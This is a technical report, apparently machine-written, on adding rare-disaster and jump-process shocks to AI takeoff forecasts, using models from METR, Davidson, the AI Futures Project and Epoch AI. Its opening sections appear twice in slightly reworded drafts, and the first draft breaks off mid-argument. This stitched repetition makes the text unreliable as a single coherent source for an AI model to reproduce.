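# Rare-disaster and jump-process methods for adding discrete shocks to AI takeoff forecasts

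## Smooth takeoff models and the shocks they leave out

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from automating part of human intellectual work to outperforming people at nearly all of it. Forecasters use quantitative models to turn assumptions about computing power, research staff and algorithms into dated milestones. Most of these models are smooth, meaning that progress may speed up or slow down but no war, pandemic, financial crisis or supply failure interrupts it. Economists, climate scientists and insurers have long had to forecast systems that such events do interrupt, and have developed methods for this, including rare-disaster models, jump processes, regime switching and extreme value theory. These methods can add shocks to a smooth takeoff forecast, where a shock is a discrete event from outside the model that changes the level or speed of AI progress. What they add depends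 on what the forecast already contains.

### From computing power to a date

The central quantity in most takeoff models is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. A laboratory can double its effective compute by doubling its chips or by finding a way to train the same system with half the computation. Chips cost money and better software takes research, so the models need paths for spending and research labour over time, and a rule for how both turn into progress. They also need a feedback term, because AI systems increasingly do the research themselves.

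METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows the machinery at its smallest. Thomas Kwa wrote it for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the model has just eight parameters. Its growth equation is:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency and S′ is how fast it grows. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much S′ rises with extra labour and compute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

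Kwa assumes that people work only on the tasks AI cannot yet do, so automating half of the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The automated fraction, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows. Better software therefore raises f, which in turn speeds up the search for better software. The model's milestone is f passing 99%, with a median forecast of 2032.

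Going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies the labour per remaining task by 50. But because α is small, software research speeds up much less, by a factor of about 2.2 if α is 0.2, a value within the range that Kwa's assumptions imply. Most of the rest of the speedup comes from compute, which Kwa lets grow 2.6-fold every year until 2029, and he notes that compute growth affects research output more than labour growth does. An interruption in the supply of chips would therefore affect the more important input. The equation has no term for such an interruption, because C and L are time series that the modeller sets in advance, and in the note they only rise.

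Larger models use more detail and ask somewhat different questions. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asks how long it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson treats this as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that training the fully capable system requires. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he finds anything from one order of magnitude to eight plausible. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, and it is a sum:

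growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of chip performance per dollar + growth of dollars spent

Counting only human investment, Davidson estimates progress of about half an order of magnitude a year, which gives a takeoff of eight years. Modeling investment more carefully lengthens this to twelve years, and including AI's own contribution to research and the wider economy shortens it to about five.

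The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts by extrapolating METR's time horizon benchmark, the length of coding task (in human working time) that AI systems can complete, until it reaches the Automated Coder, a system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, up to an AI that makes human researchers obsolete and on to superintelligence. The last stage takes months in some simulations, while in others the acceleration fades and superintelligence arrives only once more compute is available.

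*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, models an entire economy around the same loop. Investment buys compute and research, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and some of the output goes back into AI. A single imaginary planner makes every investment decision to maximise the present value of consumption. Building up the stock of compute quickly costs more than building it slowly.

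### Ten thousand runs without an interruption

Nobody knows the true value of α or the size of Davidson's compute gap, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each uncertain parameter from a stated range, runs the model, records the result, and repeats the process with new draws. Davidson's results in the Open Philanthropy report are based on 10,000 such runs.

Sorting the runs from fastest to slowest gives percentiles. The 50th percentile, or median, is the middle run, which in Davidson's case is a takeoff of 2.9 years. The 90th percentile is 12.5 years, so nine runs in ten finished sooner. The tail is the thin far end of the distribution, and here the slowest 1% of runs took 28 years or longer. The length of the tail barely affects the median. If five runs reach a milestone in 2029, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2090, the median is 2032, and it would still be 2032 if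 the last run reached it a century later.

The spread in such a table leaves out disasters, though it can look like a full account of what could happen. The computer draws the parameters before each run and holds them fixed throughout, so even ten thousand runs would not include an interruption. A 28-year takeoff in Davidson's table comes from an unlucky draw, perhaps a wide compute gap together with poor returns to research, and not from chip factories stopping in the third year.

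Wide parameter ranges are not a substitute for shocks, even though a run with slow compute growth and a run with a broken supply chain may reach the milestone in the same year. After two years of fast growth, a forecaster can reasonably discard the slow-growth runs, but an earthquake under a chip factory is no less likely in the third year. The forecast remains exposed to outside events until the milestone arrives, even as evidence reduces uncertainty about constants such as the growth rate.

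Some of the models have features that resemble shocks. In the standard version of GATE, the planner has perfect foresight, so no event can surprise it. In an optional uncertainty module, the planner does not know how much compute automation requires, and revises its beliefs and investment as automation runs ahead of or behind expectations. The planner can then be surprised, but only about a relationship that was fixed from the start. Users could also imitate some shocks by hand by capping large training runs or taxing hardware.

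The AI Futures Project comes closer to modelling discrete shocks in an aside by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its modellers, who wonders whether to treat new research paradigms "as a % chance per year of changing the slope" of the capability trend. That would be a jump process, though the event he has in mind is a breakthrough. Davidson similarly assigns about a 6% probability to a substantial discontinuity in AI progress around the human range, which he adds by judgement after running the simulation.

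### What the modellers say they leave out

The forecast behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, has the clearest list of exclusions, which covers most of the shocks this report is about. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. They assume no large-scale catastrophe such as a solar flare, a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or chosen by companies, and no significant supply chain disruption.

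They then add an "all-things-considered" forecast that accounts for influences outside the models, including geopolitics and macroeconomics. In April 2025, Lifland's two models gave him medians of 2027 and 2028, and his all-things-considered median was 2030. The extra two or three years cover everything the models miss, so readers can't work out from them how likely a war is or how long it would delay progress.

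The post announcing the AI Futures Model, which superseded this forecast in December 2025, does not repeat the list or mention war, pandemic or financial crisis. It does allow for growth in the inputs to slow as chip production, investment, recruitment or energy supply reach limits, but this is a gradual slowdown rather than a sudden shock. Lifland again set his median later than the model's output, mainly to account for unknown flaws in the model and possible data shortages. About three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that it had moved towards shorter timelines, which also leave fewer years in which a shock could occur.

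Davidson notes that his takeoff durations count only the runs that reach full automation by 2100, and that his personal estimates make no allowance for an unusually large effort to slow AI down out of caution, such as delaying deployment by more than six months. In the simulations that use his main assumptions, the 80th percentile date for full automation is 2070 and the 90th is no earlier than 2100, so the takeoff table leaves out between a tenth and a fifth of the runs, the slowest to reach full automation. Davidson does not discuss war or pandemic as interruptions in his summary. He does use the wartime expansion of munitions production to help estimate how fast spending on chips could grow, an example of how an outside event can speed progress up as well as slow it down.

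GATE's limitations section runs to several pages and covers the lack of data constraints, crude assumptions about displaced workers, the absence of competition between AI companies, and more. It doesn't mention wars, pandemics or financial crises. The closing remarks say future versions might include constraints from energy, advanced chip manufacturing and infrastructure, which are closer to such shocks but would all slow the expansion of compute steadily.

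In METR's note, which makes the boldest conditional claim of the group, Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". By a wall he means something like growth in compute and labour slowing around 2030, with no architectural breakthrough and nothing new worth spending resources on. Deliberate slowing could come as a shock, but the note does not cover outside disasters.

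The lack of any mention of these shocks is weak evidence about what the modellers believe. They may think the risk of war is too small to matter over a few years, leave it to the reader's judgement, or never have considered it. Only Lifland and Jurkovic state the exclusion outright, so their list can't be attributed to the other models. None of the models' published descriptions includes a random outside event that stops or reverses progress partway through a run.

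### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast holds only if stated events do not happen. An unconditional forecast gives the chance of the outcome whatever else happens. Elementary probability connects the two:

P(milestone by t) = P(no shock) × P(milestone by t, given no shock) + P(shock) × P(milestone by t, given a shock)

Suppose a smooth model gives a 60% chance of the milestone within ten years if nothing interrupts progress. Suppose also that an interruption in that time has a 20% chance of happening and would cut the chance of the milestone to 10%. The unconditional forecast is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%. The smooth model supplies only the 60%, so the forecaster needs another source for the 20% and the 10%.

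"Conditional" also has a looser meaning. Epoch AI calls GATE's outputs conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, because they depend on the model's specification and parameter values. Every model's output is conditional in that sense. The narrower sense, in which a forecast assumes that some event does not happen, is the one that matters for shocks, because one can estimate the event's probability and then remove the condition.

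There is a decent case for leaving shocks out of the model. People who know how AI research responds to compute have no special insight into the chance of a war over Taiwan, and a forecast that mixes the two is harder to check. A forecast conditional on no shocks also lets readers apply their own view of the risk. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for more conditional questions, such as how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They think decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because they can learn little from a bare probability about the effect of their own choices.

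I would take the argument only so far, were it used to defend current practice.

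## Smooth takeoff models and the shocks they leave out

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from automating part of human intellectual work to outperforming people at nearly all of it. Forecasters study it with models that turn assumptions about computing power, research staff and algorithms into dated milestones. Most of these models are smooth, meaning that progress may speed up or slow down but is never interrupted by a war, pandemic, financial crisis or supply failure. Economists, climate scientists and insurers have long had to forecast systems that such events do interrupt, and have developed methods for it, including rare-disaster models, jump processes, regime switching and extreme value theory. Forecasters can use these methods to add shocks to a smooth takeoff model. A shock is a discrete event from outside the model that changes the level or speed of AI progress.

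### From computing power to a date

Most takeoff models centre on effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A laboratory can double its effective compute by doubling its chips or by finding a way to train the same system with half the calculation. Chips cost money and better software takes research, so the models must specify how spending and research labour change over time and how both turn into progress. They also need a feedback term, because AI systems increasingly do the research themselves.

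METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows the machinery at its smallest. Thomas Kwa wrote it for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the model has just eight parameters. Its growth equation is:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency and S′ is how fast it grows. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute speed up software progress, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

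The fraction of tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows. Better software therefore raises f, and a higher f speeds up software research because Kwa assumes that people work only on the tasks AI cannot yet do. Automating half of the tasks doubles the labour on each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The milestone is f passing 99%, and the median forecast for it is 2032.

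Going from 50% to 99% automation multiplies the labour per remaining task by 50. But α is small. At 0.2, a value within the range that Kwa's assumptions imply, a 50-fold rise in labour speeds up software research by a factor of only about 2.2. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029, and he notes that this growth affects research output more than labour growth does. An interruption in the chip supply would therefore reduce the more influential of the two inputs, but the equation has no term for such an interruption. The modeller sets C and L in advance as time series, and in the note both series only go up.

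Larger models use more detail and address somewhat different questions. Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know how long it takes to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson treats this as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that training the fully capable system requires. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he finds anything from one order of magnitude to eight plausible. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, and it is a sum:

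growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of chip performance per dollar + growth of dollars spent

Counting only human investment, Davidson estimates growth of about half an order of magnitude a year, which implies a takeoff of eight years. Modelling investment more carefully lengthens the takeoff to twelve years, and including AI's contribution to research and the wider economy then shortens it to about five.

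The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's time horizon benchmark, the length of coding task (in human working time) that AI systems can complete, until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder, a system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model then tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, up to an AI that makes human researchers obsolete and on to superintelligence. That last stretch takes months in some simulations, but in others the acceleration dies down and superintelligence arrives only once more compute is available.

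*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, models an entire economy around the same loop. Investment buys compute and research, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and some of the output is reinvested in AI. A single hypothetical planner makes every investment decision to maximise the present value of consumption. Building the stock of compute quickly costs more than building it slowly.

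### Ten thousand runs without an interruption

Nobody knows the true value of α or the size of Davidson's compute gap, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every uncertain parameter from a stated range, runs the model, records the result, and repeats with fresh draws. Davidson's results in the Open Philanthropy report come from 10,000 such runs.

Sorting the runs from fastest to slowest gives percentiles. The 50th percentile, or median, is the middle run, which in Davidson's case is a takeoff of 2.9 years. The 90th percentile is 12.5 years, so nine runs in ten finished sooner than that. The tail is the thin far end of the distribution, and here the slowest 1% of runs took 28 years or longer. Changes in the tail barely affect the median. If five runs reach a milestone in 2029, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2090, the median is 2032, and it would still be 2032 if the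 last run came a century later.

The spread in such a table leaves out disasters that strike during a takeoff, though it is easy to assume they are included. The computer draws the parameters before each run and keeps them fixed throughout, so even ten thousand draws produce only uninterrupted paths. A 28-year takeoff in Davidson's table comes from an unlucky draw, perhaps a wide compute gap together with poor returns to research, rather than from chip factories stopping in the third year.

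Wide parameter ranges cannot fully stand in for shocks, because the ranges narrow as people learn the true growth rate, but exposure to outside events continues until the milestone is reached. A run with slow compute growth and a run with a broken supply chain may well reach the milestone in the same year. After two years of fast growth, a forecaster can reasonably discard the slow-growth runs as implausible, but that growth does not make an earthquake under a chip factory less likely in the third year.

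Some of the models have features that resemble shocks. GATE, for example, has an optional uncertainty module in which the planner does not know how much compute is needed for automation, and revises its beliefs and investment as automation proceeds faster or slower than expected. The planner can therefore be surprised, but only about a relationship that stays the same throughout the run. In the standard version, the planner has perfect foresight, so no event can be unexpected. Users can also cap large training runs or tax hardware, which could manually imitate some shocks.

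Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's modellers, comes closer to the idea in an aside, where he wonders whether to treat new research paradigms "as a % chance per year of changing the slope" of the capability trend. He is describing a jump process without using the term, though the event he has in mind is a breakthrough. Davidson, similarly, assigns a probability of about 6% to a substantial discontinuity in AI progress around the human range, and he adjusts for it by judgement after running the simulation.

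### What the modellers say they leave out

The forecast behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, has the clearest list of exclusions. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumes no large-scale catastrophe, such as a solar flare, a pandemic or nuclear war. It also assumes no slowdown imposed by governments or chosen by companies, and no significant disruption of supply chains.

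They then add an "all-things-considered" forecast that accounts for influences outside the models, including geopolitics and macroeconomics. In April 2025, Lifland's two models gave him medians of 2027 and 2028, and his all-things-considered median was 2030. Outside events therefore have some weight in the final number. But the extra two or three years combine everything the models miss, so readers can't work out from them how likely a war is or how long it would delay progress.

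When the AI Futures Model superseded this forecast in December 2025, the post announcing it did not repeat the list. The model includes no wars, pandemics or financial crises, though it does allow growth in inputs to slow gradually as chip production, investment, recruitment or energy supply run into limits. Lifland again moved his median later than the model's output, mainly to account for unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of data. About three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that it had moved towards shorter timelines, which also leave fewer years in which a shock can occur.

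Davidson's takeoff durations count only the runs that reach full automation by 2100. Under his main assumptions, full automation arrives around 2070 at the 80th percentile and no earlier than 2100 at the 90th, so the cutoff excludes the latest runs, which make up between a tenth and a fifth of the total. His personal estimates also make no allowance for an unusually large effort to slow AI down out of caution, such as delaying deployment by more than six months. His summary does not discuss war or pandemic as interruptions. Outside events can also speed progress up, and Davidson uses one such case, the wartime expansion of munitions production, to help estimate how fast spending on chips could grow.

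GATE's limitations section runs to several pages and covers, among other limitations, the lack of data constraints, crude assumptions about displaced workers and the absence of competition between AI companies. It does not list wars, pandemics or financial crises. The closing remarks suggest that future versions might include constraints from energy, advanced chip manufacturing and infrastructure, but these are standing limits on how fast compute can expand rather than discrete shocks.

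In METR's note, Kwa makes the boldest conditional claim of the group. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". By a wall he means something like growth in compute and labour slowing around 2030, with no architectural breakthrough and nothing new worth spending resources on. Deliberate slowing could come as a shock, but the note doesn't discuss outside disasters.

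When they summarise how their models work, none of these modellers describes a random outside event that stops or reverses progress partway through a run. This omission is weak evidence about what they believe. They may think the risk of war is too small to matter over a few years, leave it to the reader's judgement, or never have considered it. Only Lifland and Jurkovic explicitly mention catastrophes and supply disruptions, and it would be wrong to assume that their list applies to the other models.

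### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast holds only if stated events do not happen. An unconditional forecast gives the chance of the outcome whatever else happens. Elementary probability connects the two:

P(milestone by t) = P(no shock) × P(milestone by t, given no shock) + P(shock) × P(milestone by t, given a shock)

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of the milestone within ten years if nothing interrupts progress. If there is a 20% chance of an interruption in that time, and an interruption would cut the chance of the milestone to 10%, the unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. A smooth model supplies only the 60%, so the 20% and the 10% have to come from another source.

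"Conditional" also has a looser sense. Epoch AI calls GATE's outputs conditional forecasts rather than its own predictions, because they depend on the model's specification and parameter values. Every model's output is conditional in that sense. The narrower sense, in which the condition is that some event doesn't happen, is the one that matters for shocks, because one can estimate the event's probability and then remove the condition.

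Shocks can reasonably be left out of the model itself. People who know how AI research responds to compute have no special insight into the chance of a war over Taiwan, and a forecast that mixes the two is harder to check. A forecast conditional on no shock also lets readers apply their own view of the risk. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ask for more conditional questions, such as how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They think decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because a probability alone tells them little about the effect of their own choices.

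But that case depends on someone also forecasting worlds with shocks. The RAND proposal is for several conditional forecasts side by side, including some with shocks, and the takeoff models provide only the one without them. People also repeat a median year much more often than the condition attached to it, so a planner who hears "2032" will seldom also hear "barring a war".

### Hazard rates and the standard example

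Adding shocks to a smooth model begins with how often they come. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a shock occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Take 1,000 machines that each face a hazard rate of 0.05 a year. About 49 fail in the first year, and about 46 of the 951 survivors fail in the second. The number falls because fewer machines remain, while the risk to each survivor stays the same. (The first figure is 49 and not 50 because the risk acts continuously, and a machine that broke in March cannot break again in June.)

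If the hazard rate stays constant and the process simply starts afresh after each shock, the shocks form a Poisson process: they arrive independently, at a constant average rate, and one shock makes the next neither more nor less likely. With an average of λ shocks a year, the chance of exactly k shocks in t years is

P(k shocks) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

and the chance of none at all is e^(−λt). At 0.05 a year, 20 years bring one shock on average. Yet the chance of getting through those 20 years without any is 37%, the chance of exactly one is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%.

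This report compares the methods using one set of illustrative numbers, called the standard example. The numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of when any AI milestone will arrive or of how dangerous the world is. In the example, the milestone is 5 years away if no shocks occur. Shocks arrive as a Poisson process at a rate of 0.05 per year. Each shock causes a stall, in which progress stops and then resumes with nothing lost. The length of a stall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 years.

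The chance of no shock in 5 years is e^(−0.05 × 5) = e^(−0.25), or about 78%. The chance of exactly one shock is about 19%, and the chance of two or more is just under 3%. The chance of no shock before a milestone falls as the milestone gets further away, from 86% at 3 years to 61% at 10 years.

The chance that a stall lasts longer than x years is e^(−x/2). Half of stalls end within 1.4 years, 37% last more than 2 years, and about 8% last more than 5 years, the time the undisturbed path to the milestone takes. Counting only shocks that strike while work is under way, the average delay is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 years. Few runs have a delay close to that average. In 78% of runs there is no delay, and in the other 22% the delay averages about 2.3 years.

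## What a shock does inside a growth model

In the standard example, every stall delays a milestone by exactly as long as the stall lasts. Other shocks destroy chips, slow research without stopping it, or permanently change the pace of progress. The delay they cause depends on the growth equation and sometimes on when they strike. Losing half of all software progress could delay a milestone by five months early in a takeoff, but by little more than a week near its end.

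### Four kinds of shock

Let A be the level of whatever the model tracks, such as effective compute or software efficiency, and let g(A) be the speed at which A grows when nothing interferes. A smooth model is then the equation

dA/dt = g(A)

where dA/dt means the change in A per unit of time.

A level loss removes a fraction b of what exists at one moment, and growth continues under the old rule from the lower level:

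A → (1 − b) × A

A fire or a missile strike that destroys data centres causes a level loss in the stock of compute. Software is harder to destroy because it is easy to copy, though a company could lose methods that only a few of its staff understand.

A stall sets dA/dt to zero for a time. A government order to suspend AI research would be a stall if every laboratory obeyed it.

During a slowdown, progress runs at a fraction s of its normal speed:

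dA/dt = s × g(A), with s between 0 and 1

A shock could come from a pandemic that keeps a third of researchers away from work, an army that requisitions some of the chips, or an energy shortage (the section on stress tests examines this kind, using the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz).

A lasting change in the growth rate permanently replaces g(A) with a different function. This would happen if investors lost faith in AI and never returned, or if a permanent treaty limited the size of training runs.

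The same event can be a different kind of shock for different variables. If chip production halts, installed chips keep working, but the compute stock stops growing and slowly wears out. The halt is a stall for the compute stock but a slowdown for effective compute, because laboratories can keep improving their software with the chips they have.

Destroying installed chips reduces the stock and slows a laboratory's work on its next AI system, but it doesn't make existing systems less capable, provided someone kept a copy of the trained models. A modeller who calculates the capability of the best AI by multiplying the surviving chips by software efficiency would therefore wrongly show it falling after the shock.

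### Operational time

A single rule covers stalls and slowdowns. Let s(t) be the speed of progress at time t as a multiple of normal, so that s is 1 in ordinary times, 0 in a stall and 0.5 at half speed. The growth equation becomes

dA/dt = s(t) × g(A)

Operational time, u, counts progress in years of undisturbed work. A calendar year at half speed adds half a year to u, so du = s(t) dt. Substituting this into the growth equation gives

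dA/du = g(A)

which is the smooth model again, with u in place of the calendar. The shocks have changed the dates at which A passes each level and nothing else. If the milestone requires W years of undisturbed work, it arrives at the calendar time T for which

∫ s(t) dt from 0 to T = W

and the delay, T − W, is the integral of 1 − s(t) over the same period.

Half speed for 12 months therefore delays a milestone by 6 months. This delay doesn't depend on the function g, so it is the same for steady exponential growth and for an intelligence explosion. The delay is shorter if the milestone arrives during the slowdown. If two months of work remain when the slowdown starts, half speed stretches them to four, so the delay is two months however long the slowdown continues afterward.

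In the standard example, W is 5 years. A two-year stall that begins in the third year moves the milestone from year 5 to year 7. A half-speed slowdown beginning at the same point would have to last four years to cause the same delay.

The takeoff model behind AI 2027 already uses a similar unit. For each step between milestones, the AI Futures Project estimated how long the current human researchers would need on their own, which it called human-only time. It then estimated how much AI assistance would multiply research speed at each milestone, and simulated calendar time by moving gradually from one multiplier to the next. A shock could enter this model as a cut in the multiplier. The human-only time lost to a shock can differ from the calendar delay. When the multiplier is 8, a six-month stall loses four years of human-only research but delays the next milestone by six months.

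The rule holds only if everything that drives progress slows down together. If a government suspends research for a year while chip factories keep running, laboratories resume work with more chips than they had before, and the delay is shorter than a year. METR's small model would behave this way because its compute and labour follow series fixed to calendar dates. If experienced staff left the field during a pause, the delay would be longer than the pause.

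### When a shock destroys progress

After a level loss, the system must grow back from (1 − b) × A to A, and then it follows its old path. If growth depends only on A, the delay equals the time the system originally took to cross that range, and every remaining milestone is delayed by the same amount.

Under exponential growth with doubling time d, the delay is

d × log₂(1 / (1 − b))

If a quantity doubles every 4.5 months, losing half of it sets it back 4.5 months, whenever the loss occurs. Losing 90% sets it back about 15 months.

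Doublings need not take equally long once AI does AI research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* starts from a law of idea production that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1 − β) × E^q

METR's growth equation has the same form, with the same β and with S in place of A for software efficiency. E is research effort, q sets how much extra effort speeds up research, and θ is a constant. (Economists usually write λ for q, but λ already stands for the rate of shocks.) If AI systems do all the research, effort rises in proportion to A, and the law becomes

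dA/dt = c × A^(1 + ε), with ε = q − β

When ε is above zero, each doubling is quicker than the last and A reaches infinity at a finite date. For illustration, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use q = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so that ε is 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a growth rate equivalent to a 4.5-month doubling time, infinity is 16.65 months away. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the date marks the point where the equation has certainly stopped applying, and Li and colleagues do not offer it as a forecast. (They also study a version in which improvements arrive at random, which belongs with jump-diffusion processes.)

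The time remaining under this law is 1 / (ε × c × A^ε). A shock that removes a fraction b of A multiplies that time by (1 − b)^(−ε). If the shock halves A, the factor is 2^0.39, or 1.31. This adds 5.2 months when 16.65 months are left, and about nine days when one month is left.

The table shows how many months each of four shocks delays a milestone. For exponential growth, the table assumes the milestone is at least six months of work away. For accelerating growth, the milestone is the point when the modeled quantity reaches infinity.

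| Shock | Exponential growth, 4.5-month doubling | Accelerating growth, 16.65 months left | Accelerating growth, 1 month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose half of A | 4.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Lose 90% of A | 14.9 | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| Stall for 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Half speed for 12 months | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Late in an explosion, a month-long halt to all research delays the end by more than losing half of all software progress does. This is true only if ε is positive. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds effort, ε is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last, and a late loss causes a longer delay than an early one.

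Nobody knows which case applies. In 38% of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations using Eli Lifland's parameters, research taste alone was enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed take less time than the one before. In the median simulation, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

### Lasting changes in the growth rate

A lasting change acts like a permanent slowdown. If speed drops to a fraction s of its original value when R years of work remain, that work takes R / s years instead, so the delay is proportional to the work remaining. Under exponential growth, a level loss delays all later milestones by the same amount of time.

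A shock that slows growth can cause a much longer delay than a one-time drop in level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, extrapolates the trend to AI that can do tasks taking a person one month. Halving the time horizon would delay that point by only 0.6 years, about the time one doubling takes. Making each doubling take twice as long would delay it by a further 4.8 years.

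Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that slower growth in compute would slow the growth of time horizons in direct proportion. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and that algorithms improve according to Jones's law with experimental compute as the only research input. In the long run, algorithms then grow q/β times as fast as experimental compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and in this model that can happen only if the horizon is a power of effective compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons.

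Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms. When they plotted horizon against compute on logarithmic scales, they got roughly straight lines of similar slope. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. They don't regard the evidence as decisive. They inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks, the lines flatten somewhat at the top, and the test covered only two families.

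They then applied the result to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In that scenario, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because that harder milestone comes later and more of the progress towards it has to happen while compute is growing slowly.

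These delay estimates assume that abundant AI labour cannot make up for scarce compute, which excludes an explosion driven by software alone. They also use a seven-month doubling time, but Daniel Kokotajlo noted in December 2025 that the more recent trend was closer to four months. On the faster trend, AI would pass more of the milestones before compute growth slowed, and the delays would shrink.

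OpenAI's projected slowdown is gradual and planned. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes another gradual slowdown, in which projects take longer to complete and investors prefer to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold, checking the returns on each step before paying for the next. In the same equations, a sudden loss of investor confidence would appear as a drop on a single date.

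A new rule could change the form of the growth law as well as its speed. Suppose a government required every new system to wait three months before doing any research. Li and colleagues show that in a deterministic version of the feedback loop, any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it, however short, prevents an explosion in the strict mathematical sense, in which A reaches infinity in finite time. Growth remains faster than exponential.

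### From lost compute to lost research speed

A war or an earthquake might destroy half of a laboratory's chips, but operational time needs the resulting speed of research, s. The link is an elasticity, the percentage change in research speed for each 1% change in compute. If the elasticity is a constant η, losing a fraction x of compute leaves

s = (1 − x)^η

Research slows in proportion to the loss of compute at η = 1, but at η = 0.2 it barely slows until most of the chips are gone. The next table shows the delay, calculated in operational time, when a laboratory loses compute for 12 months and then gets it back.

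| Elasticity, η | Speed without half the compute | Delay | Speed without 90% of the compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 1.6 months | 63% | 4.4 months |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.5 months | 32% | 8.2 months |
| 1.0 | 50% | 6.0 months | 10% | 10.8 months |
| 1.4 | 38% | 7.5 months | 4% | 11.5 months |

The choice of elasticity changes the delay from a 50% loss almost fivefold. It matters less for a 90% loss, which is severe under almost any assumption.

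Takeoff models handle the elasticity differently. In METR's model, it is the exponent on compute, ζ. In the main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute is the only research input, so the elasticity is q. An appendix adds human labour through a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. If labour has a share α, the elasticity falls to (1 − α) × q. Their forecast of delays still holds if labour growth slows along with compute growth, but it is too pessimistic if labour keeps growing at the old rate.

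A constant elasticity implies that labour can always make up for missing compute if there is enough of it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more flexible function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which has a parameter, ρ, for how easily one input replaces the other:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is research compute, L is cognitive labour from people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. F is research effort, which enters Jones's law raised to the power q. The function is Cobb-Douglas when ρ is zero, and the scarcer input limits F when ρ is negative.

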